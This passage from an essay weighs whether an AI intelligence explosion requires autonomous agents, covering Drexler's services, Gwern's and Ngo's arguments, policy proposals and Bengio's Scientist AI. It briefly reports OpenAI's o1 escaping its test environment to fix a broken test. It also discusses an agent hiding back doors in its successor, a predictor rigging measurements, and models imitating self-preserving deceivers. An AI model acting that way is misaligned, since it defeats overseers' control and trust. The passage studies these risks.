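| Agree on an aim | A conversational service explains the possible repairs and their costs | Choose one |
| Define success | A specification service turns the aim into tests and a computing budget | Check the tests |
| Search | One service proposes new memory components, another trains small models that use them, and a third scores the models | Watch for problems |
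| Store | A library service files the best component with a description of what it does | Nothing |
| Build | A development service trains a new version of the product, and critic services try to make it fail | Decide whether to release it |
| Reuse | A development service builds the component into the services that propose, train and score | Set priorities |

In the last stage, the services that search for new components have better memories themselves, so their next search may find more. Yet no service has modified itself, and none has the goal of making AI more intelligent.

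People are involved at several stages, but Drexler thinks they need not slow the loop down. He distinguishes participating in the research, which puts people inside the loop where they can delay it, from guiding and monitoring it. People who guide the research set aims and assess results, while people who monitor it watch for danger and step in if necessary. Both guidance and monitoring can go on while the search runs at machine speed.

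If he is right, running more experiments does not take more human work, which removes much of the human bottleneck. But this works only if a few people can define in advance what counts as an improvement. Some of AlphaEvolve's users spent months doing that for a single problem. Drexler himself expected in 2019 that automated searches would depend on people to define the range of designs, and that basic innovations would need human insight "for some time to come".

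The search stage also has a good deal of autonomy, since it may run thousands of cycles without anyone's approval. Drexler's loop therefore still involves autonomy, though it avoids putting all the planning into one system.

### What Drexler grants to agents

Drexler's model includes agents as "useful products, not necessary components". A system that can develop any service can develop an agent when somebody orders one. He thinks people will probably build general-purpose agents unless something actively prevents it, because so many want to. But he expects highly capable services to exist by then, and thinks they could help keep the agents under control. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

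Drexler also accepts that competition will give AI direct control wherever speed is critical, as in missile defence and financial trading. But he argues that quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and a leader can choose among them quickly. The United States has planned its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy provides for a very swift response. He therefore expects senior people to keep their authority.

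The only agents Drexler considers unnecessary are general-purpose ones that transform themselves. His services include "stable, task-focused agents", and a present-day coding agent fits that description quite well. It receives a task, works on it for some hours, delivers the result and stops, without retraining itself along the way. It therefore counts as both a service by Drexler's definition and a software agent by the usual one.

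Drexler gives a strong argument that an intelligence explosion does not require one self-improving agent. The same argument is much weaker support for the claim that an explosion does not require mature agents, because some of the services might have to be mature agents. For example, finding out why the last three training runs failed could be a bounded task and still take a month of independent work. Drexler and Ngo disagree mainly about whether such tasks break down into simpler ones.

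### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agrees with much of this. He thinks services will probably replace people in most of the difficult mental work they do well before any single system can do nearly all of it. But he doubts that a collection of limited services could compete with a unified agent for long.

His first reason is that many complex tasks are hard to divide into separate parts. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and essays, drew on broad background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. It is hard to see how a service for understanding ideas could pass all this to a service for writing essays. Research has similar problems. The cause of a failed training run might be in the code, the data or the hardware, and a system may need to have seen all three to interpret a clue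 in any one of them.

Handing work over also risks losing essential details. If a project needs 50 handovers and each has a 2% chance of losing one, the chance of losing none is only 36%. A single agent has fewer handovers, though it can also forget things or get stuck on a bad idea. The agent in AgentDiscover, the program-search system, did better partly because it regularly restarted with an empty context.

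Ngo objects to modules only when people have to specify or understand their roles. His reason is that engineers have repeatedly found that a system trained as a whole outperforms one built from hand-designed parts. He adds that if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the brain would too.

He also argues that services would merge. People use mostly the same mental abilities for everything they do, so if many services need similar abilities, it is more efficient to build them once. This has largely happened, and the same language model can now translate, write code and summarize a legal document. But merging services makes a system more general without making it autonomous, so a chatbot that can help with every part of AI research, one question at a time, is still a tool.

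Coordination is a more serious problem. In the example of the forgetful coding service, something had to recognize that a component developed for a product would also help the research services. Ngo expects that combining modules for unfamiliar tasks will take a broad understanding of the world, and that a service in charge of many others would have to carry out and monitor plans over long periods. A service that could do all this sounds like a mature agent. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the coordinator from smaller services too, but then the question is how well it would compete.

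People could do the coordinating instead, but their speed might then limit the loop. Fixed rules could also do it, as in AlphaEvolve, but only for problems that somebody has already set up. So this objection comes closest to showing that a fast explosion needs mature agents, but nobody has shown that coordinating AI research is too hard for a mixture of rules, narrow services and occasional human decisions. In the comparison of program-search systems running on the same model, fixed rules achieved most of the improvement.

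Ngo's other arguments are about what happens later. He sees no reason for a company to keep a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's advice, and without one, the company's separate AIs may merge into a single system that makes decisions and acts on them. He expects unified agents to overtake services eventually because they would be more efficiently organized and work harder at improving themselves. Both predictions are plausible, but agents can overtake services only if services are ahead first, so an intelligence explosion could begin with services and finish with agents.

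### Gwern's economic argument

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that agents will beat tools both at making money and at thinking. He offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always at least match a tool. An agent can behave like a tool by taking no action except to answer, and it does better whenever other actions help. The proof depends on the agent having enough data to learn when not to act. It also doesn't show how large the advantage is, and a tool slightly worse than the best agent might still be good enough to start an intelligence explosion.

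The economic argument is that removing people saves time and money. If a person causes half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed. The better the program gets, the more the firm gains by removing the person, even if the replacement is worse in some respects. Gwern adds that people seldom want advice for its own sake. They use a map program to get somewhere, and would usually be happy not to drive. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents, but says the pressure to adopt them will always be there.

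This argument convincingly explains what companies will want, but it does not show that tools can't produce an intelligence explosion. People may be too slow to approve every trade but fast enough to approve every new model. Drexler's separation of the research loop from the people who guide it also partly answers the argument, since it removes people from the fast part of the process without handing the whole project to an agent. RAND's Tool World does set a low limit on what tools can achieve, but only by assumption.

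The trading example is also weaker evidence for agents than it looks, because a program that replaces a trader may follow a few fixed rules, just as a thermostat replaces a person who would otherwise keep adjusting the heating. Saving human time is a reason to automate in general, but it favours mature agents only where the work is too varied for anything simpler.

### Gwern's technical argument

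Gwern considers his second argument more important. He argues that a system that can choose what to learn from will learn better than one that takes whatever it is given, and that choosing is a kind of action.

He cites a standard result about learning from chosen examples. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a material melts, which may be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. Tests at random temperatures would have to land very close to the melting point on both sides, which takes on the order of 1,000 tests. A system that always tests the middle of the remaining range halves that range every time. After ten tests, the range is

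1,000 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 1 degree

If the permitted error is a fraction ε of the range, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Few real problems are this simple, but the gain can be very large.

Gwern finds useful choices at every level of machine learning:

- Within one answer, a network can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on and how long to compute.
- During training, a system can choose the next examples and the size of each adjustment to the network.
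- In design, a search can choose the network's layout.
- In the outside world, a system can choose which experiment to try next.

Experiments matter most when success is rare. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a system learning from a record of a million random movements might not have a single successful grip to learn from. A system that tries its best guess, sees what happens and improves the guess can learn to grip. Gwern says that a tool, by contrast, gives its best guess from the data it has and stops there.

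Gwern identifies a real weakness in Karnofsky's proposal. A planner with fixed data cannot discover a training method whose merits only a new experiment would reveal. Gwern also uses the map example against the proposal. Drivers who follow the program's routes change the traffic, so the program already affects the roads it describes, without accounting for all the effects.

But most of these choices do not require a mature agent. The rule "test the middle of the remaining range" can be written in one line, and every modern chatbot routinely selects which parts of its input to concentrate on. Gwern and Drexler cite some of the same 2017 papers, in which one learning system searched for better network layouts or training rules for another. They agree about what the experiments achieved, but Drexler describes them as the automation of research by specialized services, while Gwern describes them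 as examples of the value of agency.

Gwern's and Ngo's arguments are stronger together than either is alone. The technical argument shows that something in the loop has to choose experiments and react to the results. A mature agent is necessary only if choosing the next experiment well requires understanding the whole project, which is Ngo's point about tasks that can't be divided.

The history of language models gives mixed support to Gwern's view. They acquired much of their general ability by predicting a huge body of existing text that they had no part in choosing, which would be surprising if intelligence depended on taking actions. Laboratories then added reinforcement learning, and the resulting reasoning models have improved much faster than other models, which fits Gwern's view better. But engineers and their training software usually selected the tasks, so the models learned from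 actions without choosing what to train on.

Training of this kind may also produce agents even if nobody wants them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, claims that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If this tendency is general, training that makes models better at solving hard problems also makes them more inclined to pursue goals, and laboratories may find it difficult to get the ability without the inclination. However, o1 had access to a computer in that test. A model that can only return text may suggest a way out, but a person or another program would have to run the commands.

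### People with machines

Comparisons between AI agents and people can be unfair if they ignore the machines people can use. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that AI agents may not be radically superior to combinations of humans and non-agentic machines. An agent that can do a year of research in a week would be much faster than an unaided scientist, but its lead might be much smaller over a scientist with an equally good model that answers questions, writes programs and analyses data on request.

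Critics often respond with the example of chess, where for a time a person with a program could beat the program alone. In Gwern's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players relied mostly on the program and contributed by choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now mainly help with preparation, such as looking for new opening moves.

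The chess example is good evidence that a partnership can be temporary. If AI becomes better than people at every part of research, scientists who overrule it will mostly do harm, and Grace's combination will lose to the AI alone. But the chess program did not become an agent in any deeper sense when it stopped needing a human partner, since the same program can display its best move or play it. Its moves had improved, so the example shows that human help can stop being useful while the program still works as a tool.

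Chess also has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, which research lacks. In spring 2026, Anthropic's best model still could not reliably improve on a researcher who was already on a good track. Research was then rather like chess in the 1990s, when human choices still improved the result. That stage may not last long. Once it ends, a laboratory that approved every suggestion without reading it would lose little time and no quality. It could technically continue an intelligence explosion with tools, but would have little reason besides safety to use them instead of agents.

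### The adoption of agents in 2025 and 2026

Gwern predicted that organisations would prefer agents unless the agents were considerably worse. The leading AI laboratories do prefer them, and at OpenAI agents already work more hours than the researchers. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, laboratories make their models more like agents because it makes business sense and their users want it, the same reasons Gwern gave.

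His prediction about removing people has only partly come true. The share of Anthropic's research that AI systems complete with only high-level supervision rose quickly during 2026. But people still did or closely supervised most of the work, and OpenAI's researchers often had to step in during longer tasks.

There is less evidence for the claim that agents are more intelligent as well as more convenient. In the program-search comparison, putting an agent in charge improved results only slightly on most tasks. Agents may do much better on open-ended research, which these tests do not cover.

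Some of this history also supports Drexler. The agents in use are mostly bounded and work on tasks that people assign, while separate training systems produce the next version. But he expected many specialized services to come first, and a few general models do most of the jobs instead. Laboratories also adopted agents quickly once models could work for hours without losing track, which suggests that progress in the models determined the timing.

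Adoption of this kind makes mature agents more likely to be part of any intelligence explosion that comes from today's laboratories. It is weak evidence about whether an explosion could have happened without them, because no leading laboratory is seriously trying another way.

### Choosing tools by policy

If companies will not stop at tools voluntarily, governments could try to make them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, argues for this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Max Tegmark, another physicist at the institute, has also argued for controllable tool AI instead of AGI.

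Aguirre thinks of AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He accepts systems that are high in only one or two of these, such as AlphaFold. He proposes that nobody build systems that are high in all three until they are guaranteed to be secure. Developers could keep building other kinds of AI, but *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to do instead, says that society would also need new institutions to manage them. Aguirre concedes that the industry is not following this path.

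His argument requires tools to be useful enough that people would accept the restriction. Gwern's economic argument is a reason to doubt that the restriction would last, since any company or country that broke it would gain an advantage. Drexler is more hopeful about incentives. If services can deliver everything that a general-purpose agent can, and sooner, then developers would lose very little under a rule that favours services. Laboratories have adopted agents quickly, which suggests that they, at least, would expect a substantial loss.

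A ban on highly autonomous general systems might also fail to prevent an intelligence explosion. In Drexler's model, the services are general only as a collection, so each one could fall below the legal limit. A regulator would have to look at what the services do together, including how many research cycles they complete between human decisions.

Enforcement would be difficult even for single systems. *Need-to-knows about AI neural networks*, an earlier chapter of Aguirre's essay, describes a spectrum from passive tools to autonomous agents, with no sharp line between them. A company can move a model along that spectrum by changing the harness, which is ordinary software and far cheaper to make than the model. Lawmakers who wanted to allow bounded services but ban autonomous agents would have to decide how to classify a coding agent that works alone for two days and then stops.

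## Whether a predictor without goals could do the research

Drexler divides research among many limited services. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a single system that might have more knowledge than any scientist but would only answer questions. It would be a predictor, a system trained to identify what is true or likely, with no goal of its own in the world. If a predictor could guide AI research, an intelligence explosion might not require mature agents or a network of services.

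### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called "Scientist AI". Bengio and colleagues think agency requires intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to have great intelligence, very few affordances and no goals.

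The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and gives each theory a weight:

weight ∝ 2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

A theory that takes 10 more bits to write down than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight, so it has to fit the data about a thousand times better to reach the same weight.

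An inference machine then answers questions. It takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories. Suppose someone asks whether a new training method will work. If theories with 70% of the weight give it a 90% chance, and the rest give it a 20% chance, the answer is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate this average. Bengio and colleagues plan to train it partly on artificial examples from the world model. They compare this to self-play in Go, where the rules fit on one page but playing well requires a large network. They acknowledge that researchers have tried the method only on short theories in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

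Scientist AI has no memory of its own between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer.

Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for the predictor. It could help scientists in any field, block dangerous actions by other AI systems, and help people build superintelligent AI. For the last of these, researchers would ask it whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to make one. The argument for using a predictor here is that it would be easier to trust, not that it would be faster. An agent that helped to design its successor might hide back doors in the code, which a system with no goals would have no reason to do.

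### LawZero's work since 2025

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI. The non-profit started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars.

Its main publications so far are theoretical. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if it never rewards the system for what its answers bring about. They call this condition consequence invariance. Their central result is

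probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose all possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The theorem does not give values for R or C. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both to be small, but only for harms that require many coordinated wrong answers.

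The design also depends on converting ordinary text into a special form before training. The 2026 paper lists what this conversion must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. One of LawZero's experiments on existing models found that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect and locate artificial disturbances to their own internal activity. None of this work establishes how capable a full-sized Scientist AI would be, so its usefulness for AI research has to be judged from the design and from what other models can do.

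### A research cycle of questions and answers

Bengio and colleagues describe science as a cycle in which scientists form competing theories from data, design experiments to distinguish between them, and run those experiments to get more data. In their plan, the predictor supplies the theories and suggests experiments, which people carry out.

The system chooses an experiment by estimating each candidate's expected information gain, which is how much the result would reduce uncertainty about the theories on average. Suppose a laboratory has removed near-duplicate pages from its training text, and a small language model has improved. The predictor assigns equal probability to the explanation that repeated text was wasting the model's training and the explanation that the filter happened to remove a lot of junk.

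| Next experiment | Chance of improvement if repetition was the problem | Chance of improvement if junk was the problem | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same test | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Try the filter on computer code | 60% | 40% | 0.03 bits |
| Remove the duplicates but put the junk back | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

One bit of information would settle the question. The laboratory would learn nothing about the cause by repeating the test, because it should expect the same result under both explanations. Putting the junk back is the best choice. If the model still improves, the probability that repetition was the problem rises from 50% to 90%.

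An engineer could use the predictor like this:

1. Ask which experiment would reveal most about why the filter works.
2. Write the code for that experiment, perhaps with the predictor's help, and run it.
3. Add the result to the data.
4. Ask again, giving the predictor the enlarged data because it remembers nothing.
5. After enough rounds, train a new predictor with the best method found, and put the next questions to that.

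Step 5 makes this a loop of AI improving AI. Predictors have an advantage here because they are meant to predict accurately, and their accuracy on unseen data can be scored automatically. Consequence invariance requires this kind of score, since it forbids developers from choosing between versions based on what happened after deployment. A laboratory that kept whichever predictor had sped up its research most would apparently break this rule.

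The engineer still has to supply a purpose. Information gain measures how much an experiment would teach, but not how important that knowledge is. A bit of information about why the filter works counts the same as a bit about something trivial. The engineer therefore has to decide which theories matter and how much computing power to use on them. The engineer also keeps the records, notices when a result has made the original question pointless, and decides when to stop.

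Much of the remaining work is clerical. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of agents on physics research from start to finish, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 194 tool calls per task at its highest setting and took 1.7 hours. If a person carried out each call by hand, at two minutes apiece, the task would take about 6.5 hours longer, or nearly five times as long in total. That person could also do only one task at a time, while a laboratory can run many agents at once.

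A simple script could do most of this clerical work in AI research, because the experiments already run on computers. Choosing which questions are worth studying would be harder to automate, but the leading laboratories mostly leave that to people even when they use agents.

### Research-level answers in physics

The best evidence on question answering as a research method comes from theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. Each problem had an answer that a program could check, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Each AI system attempted each problem once with web search and once without, and got no hints.

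| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra cost less than $3 per problem. Some of its answers looked wrong at first, but in every case except one the mistake was in the expert's solution.

Each system was an agent, with a harness that let it write and run programs even when it had no web search. To a physicist, using one looks just like using a predictor, since a short question goes in and an answer comes out. One of the black-hole problems leads to equations with no exact solution, so the system must write a numerical program, run it and check the output. A model that could only return text would have needed someone to run the program for it.

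*TheoPhysEval* therefore doesn't measure what a pure predictor could do, although the runs without web search give a hint. Without it, Astra solved three fewer problems and Opus solved just as many, even though many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the literature. Most of the necessary knowledge was already in the models, so it is more plausible that a predictor could do the research. A third set of runs, in which the models could not execute programs, would have been more informative.

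The problems were also very well defined. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, which apply known techniques to extend an existing result. Before a calculation like this in real research, somebody must propose a theory, find a good question to ask about it, and turn that question into something calculable. In the researchers' experience, current agents are not good at switching to a related problem when the original proves too hard. When asked to suggest new problems, the agents concentrate on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. Chandra and colleagues could not quantify these impressions, which may nonetheless help explain why agents had solved major open problems in mathematics but had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

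The one problem that no system solved was to find the equation behind a given curve. A world model is meant to find the rule that produced some data, so this failure is relevant to Scientist AI. It is at most weak evidence against it, because it is only one problem and the solution involves some play on the terms in the question.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

The most serious objection to predictors as a separate route is that they are easy to turn into agents. Bengio and colleagues pointed this out themselves in 2025. Someone could write a harness that repeats four steps:

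1. List some possible actions.
2. For each action, ask the predictor how likely it is to achieve the goal.
3. Carry out the most promising action.
4. Add what happened to the record, and start again.

A programmer could write a basic harness in an afternoon. The result is a software agent, although the predictor inside it still has no goal or memory. The agent's goal is a line of text in the harness, and the record serves as its memory.

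However, an agent that is easy to build need not be mature. Suppose a research project involves 20 decisions with 10 options each. The harness couldn't ask the predictor about all 10²⁰ possible plans. It could ask about one decision at a time, which takes only 200 questions, but then the predictor must predict how each choice will affect an outcome that may be months away. Something also has to generate the options. Scientist AI includes a generator that proposes ideas for a neutral estimator to evaluate, but its proposals would have to be good.

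Experience with language models supports this caution. A harness was enough to turn Claude Opus 3 into an agent, but time horizons took two more years of better models and training to grow from minutes to hours. A harness would therefore turn a predictor into a mature agent only if the predictor were already very good at judging long projects, in which case it would have had most of the agent's ability before the harness was added.

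Bengio and colleagues reply that a second copy of Scientist AI could act as a guardrail, withholding any answer that is too likely to cause harm. They admit that preventing misuse will also take laws and treaties. Their reply is about safety, and the guardrail would not necessarily stop an intelligence explosion. If a harness sent only questions about how to train better models, they might all pass the guardrail's checks unless it counted faster AI progress as a harm.

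Bengio now plans to turn the predictor into an agent himself. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he presented non-agentic AI as a possible first step towards safe agents. A year later, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an agentic Scientist AI was the next step after the guardrail. Once you have an honest predictor, he said, "you can actually just produce a policy out of it" by asking about actions. He wants to avoid training a clever agent separately from its guardrail, because the agent might learn to propose actions that the guardrail misjudges. His solution relies partly on the predictor estimating how reliable its own answers are, so that it can reject questions it can't answer well. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) confirms that the organisation is working on agentic extensions.

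### Whether a predictor would have goals anyway

A critic could object that Scientist AI is goal-directed from the start, because choosing the most informative experiment means pursuing information. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed only if it prefers one state of its environment to another. Information gain concerns the system's uncertainty about theories, so choosing experiments by it doesn't obviously count. But Bengio and colleagues recognise the danger that a system selecting for information might suggest tampering with its source, for instance by rigging a measurement so that it always gives a clear result. They would try to prevent this by having the predictor reason about a hypothetical world in which it cannot affect the experiment.

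The objection still holds for the research cycle as a whole, because every experiment serves the goal of building a better model. While an engineer asks the questions and runs the experiments, that goal is the engineer's. Once software does both, the complete system is an agent by the usual definition. But the predictor can be the same in both cases, so the most intelligent part of the cycle doesn't need a goal of its own.

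A predictor might also pick up goals from its training text, a criticism Bengio and colleagues make of ordinary language models. People are agents, so a model that learns to continue what people write also learns to imitate agents, including ones that deceive others or try to preserve themselves.

Their remedy is a special form of training text. The data would never state that the Earth is flat, only that a certain person wrote that it is. During training, the predictor must also estimate how likely the claim is to be true, because its truth is one possible reason the person wrote it. Users can then ask whether the Earth is flat rather than what people would say about it. Hidden goals would also be at a disadvantage because they would make a theory longer, which lowers its weight, and would probably make its predictions worse.

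*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that Scientist AI would suffer the same alignment failures as agents and that the method falls short in theory and practice. Bengio and colleagues concede part of this in their 2026 paper. On most subjects outside science and mathematics, the data consist almost entirely of what people have said. They assume that the predictor will still learn to separate truth from opinion on those subjects, and they treat this as a claim to test. If the assumption fails, Scientist AI would be less trustworthy, and perhaps dangerous to rely on for designing its successor. But it still could not act without a harness or a person following its advice.

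### World models and agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and showed how to recover this model from the agent's choices. The result does not show that a predictive model must belong to an agent.

A button that sometimes opens a door can illustrate the idea behind the proof. Suppose the agent must choose between two goals for the next 100 presses: the door opens more than 50 times, or it opens 50 times or fewer. If the agent chooses "more than 50", the number is raised to 60, then 70, and so on. If its choice switches at about 70, the agent is acting as if each press has about a 70% chance of opening the door. If it also reliably picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, the true chance must be close to 70%.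 An agent that made such choices well throughout its environment would reveal an accurate model of the whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that an agent can only partly observe.

The theorem does not imply the converse, that anything with a good world model is an agent. A weather model, for example, can predict a storm without having any goals. The proof assumes an agent that succeeds at achieving goals, so it does not apply to a predictor that never acts.

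The theorem also doesn't show whether a system could *learn* an excellent world model without acting. Gwern argued that the system would need to choose its own experiments. In Bengio's design, people can run the experiments that the predictor suggests, so the predictor gets the data without acting, though it must wait for people to run them.

The theorem suggests that much of what makes a general agent capable is knowledge that a predictor could also have. Training a mature agent also produces a world model, whether or not the laboratory wants one. If a laboratory instead trains an excellent predictor, it has done much of the work of building a mature agent, even if it never writes the harness.

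### A separate route or a stage

In principle, predictors are a separate route to an intelligence explosion. An engineer could ask a predictor how to train a better one, run the experiments it suggests, and repeat the process with the new predictor. None of the objections shows that this loop would stall. It might be slow, and the predictor would have to help with much vaguer questions than those in *TheoPhysEval*, but a mature agent would face those questions too.

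A predictor good enough to guide AI research would probably soon become part of an agent. The harness needed to turn it into one is simple, companies have strong commercial reasons to prefer agents, and even LawZero intends to build one. A laboratory might hold back for safety, and a delay of even a few months could matter a great deal if each new predictor helped to produce the next quickly. But every laboratory with such a predictor would have to decide to hold back again with each generation.

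Predictors may never do AI research without agents, because agents already do much of the work. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics worry Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because leading models are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. LawZero itself plans to use Scientist AI first to check the actions of existing agents, and if it enters AI research in that role, it will be added to a process that agents already run.

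## Growth through many agents working together

The loops described so far improve something that a single system uses, such as its model, code or training method. Adding more agents could also raise capability, because a group might do what none of its members can do alone, and the group could keep growing even if the underlying model hardly changed. This route requires agents by definition, but each one might not have to be very mature, just as a company can design an airliner although no single employee could.

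### Vinge's network

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence, one of which was a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users. He saw this route as a way of amplifying human intelligence. He suggested, for example, that designers of software for group work think of the group as a "combination organism". He thought the internet was advancing faster than anything else on his list and might bring about the Singularity first.

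His evidence was modest. He believed that the computer systems of 1993 would have collapsed under their own complexity without USENET, an early collection of online discussion groups where system administrators helped one another. People used the network to help keep it running, which is a small feedback loop, but nothing about it suggests runaway growth.

Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, listed "Computer Networks plus Humanity" as a separate route to the singularity. He noted that however good the network is, there are only a few billion people, while machines have much more room to grow. A network that keeps growing must therefore eventually consist mostly of machines, and agents are the machines best able to do what its human users do.

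### Intelligence as a social achievement

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the usual picture of the singularity, a single mind that raises itself to godlike intelligence, is almost certainly wrong. They argue that intelligence has many dimensions, so such a mind would have no single quantity to keep increasing. They add that "human-level" intelligence is a property of groups, because most of what a person can do depends on knowledge that other people discovered and passed on.

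Evans and colleagues argue mainly from history. They describe several earlier "intelligence explosions", each of which produced a new kind of social unit instead of a better individual brain. Intelligence in primates rose with the size of their groups. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let people coordinate work for longer than any participant's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, but the system still worked. They expect the next explosion to come from institutions in which billions of people work with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions.

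Their experimental evidence comes from single models. In an earlier study, they found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B don't improve just by thinking for longer. The models' written reasoning contains something like a conversation, in which different voices propose, question and check ideas. When the researchers strengthened this conversational style, the models became more accurate on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made the style more common.

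Evans and colleagues propose that an agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a different part of the problem, and combine their results. Any copy that got stuck could do the same. They also want agents to fill fixed roles, as judges and attorneys do in a court, and to check one another's work. They do not measure how much more capable agents organized this way would be.

The experiments support the proposal less than they seem to. If one model can take every part in a debate, that is evidence that debate helps, but also that a single machine can do it. The historical pattern may instead have arisen because nobody could redesign a brain, so for thousands of years people could become more capable quickly only by organising better. But a laboratory can train a better model in months, and much of the recent growth in agents' time horizons seems to have come from better models,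 not from larger groups.

Evans and colleagues insist that people will remain in the loop. Anthropic is less sure, and expects some institutions to become hybrids of people and AI and others to consist only of agents, wherever agents are faster or cheaper. Evans and colleagues also write that the intelligence explosion is in a sense "already here", but they use the term for any major change in how minds work together, whether or not the change is self-reinforcing.

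### More copies of the same researcher

More simply, research labour can grow without new institutions: when each agent needs less compute, the same hardware runs more of them. A new copy of an agent is ready immediately, without the decades it takes to raise and educate a human researcher.

Suppose a laboratory has enough hardware for 10,000 agents, and their research halves the cost of running an agent. The laboratory can now run 20,000. Suppose also that research output rises as labour to the power of 0.5, because agents duplicate one another's work. Output is then

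2^0.5 ≈ 1.4 times

what it was before. To double its output, the laboratory would need another halving of costs, which would give it 40,000 agents.

If the extra research also brings the next halving sooner, the process becomes self-reinforcing. Ord calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion because the number of workers multiplies while each worker's intelligence stays the same. As in the growth equation, this happens only if the additional labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

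### Teams against single agents

The example assumes that additional agents are useful, which is true of only some tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team. In the simplest, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. The other three used a coordinator to direct the agents, debate among equals, or both. The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

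| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

A team with a coordinator raised the success rate in financial analysis from 35% to 63%, a relative increase of about 80%. Averaged over all tasks and teams, the effect was almost exactly zero.

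Financial analysis divides naturally into separate tasks. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's official filings and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. Minecraft tasks are sequential; to make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. The multi-agent team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although only the crafting agent was necessary. Their messages used computing that the agents could have used for thinking.

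Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This need not stop collective growth, since an intelligence explosion depends on problems that single agents can't yet solve. It is more worrying that the number of reasoning steps grew faster than the size of the team. The researchers therefore predicted that with a fixed budget of tokens (pieces of words), each agent in a team of more than three or four would have too few left for its own work. But the budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt, and nobody had trained the models to work in teams.

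### Better teamwork or more thinking

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model for teamwork. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others, which share files and a message board. After each task, every copy receives the same reward, based on what the group achieved. Zarov and colleagues compared the organisation with a single agent, a single agent that had to write as much as the whole organisation, and eight agents that worked separately before another copy chose the best answer.

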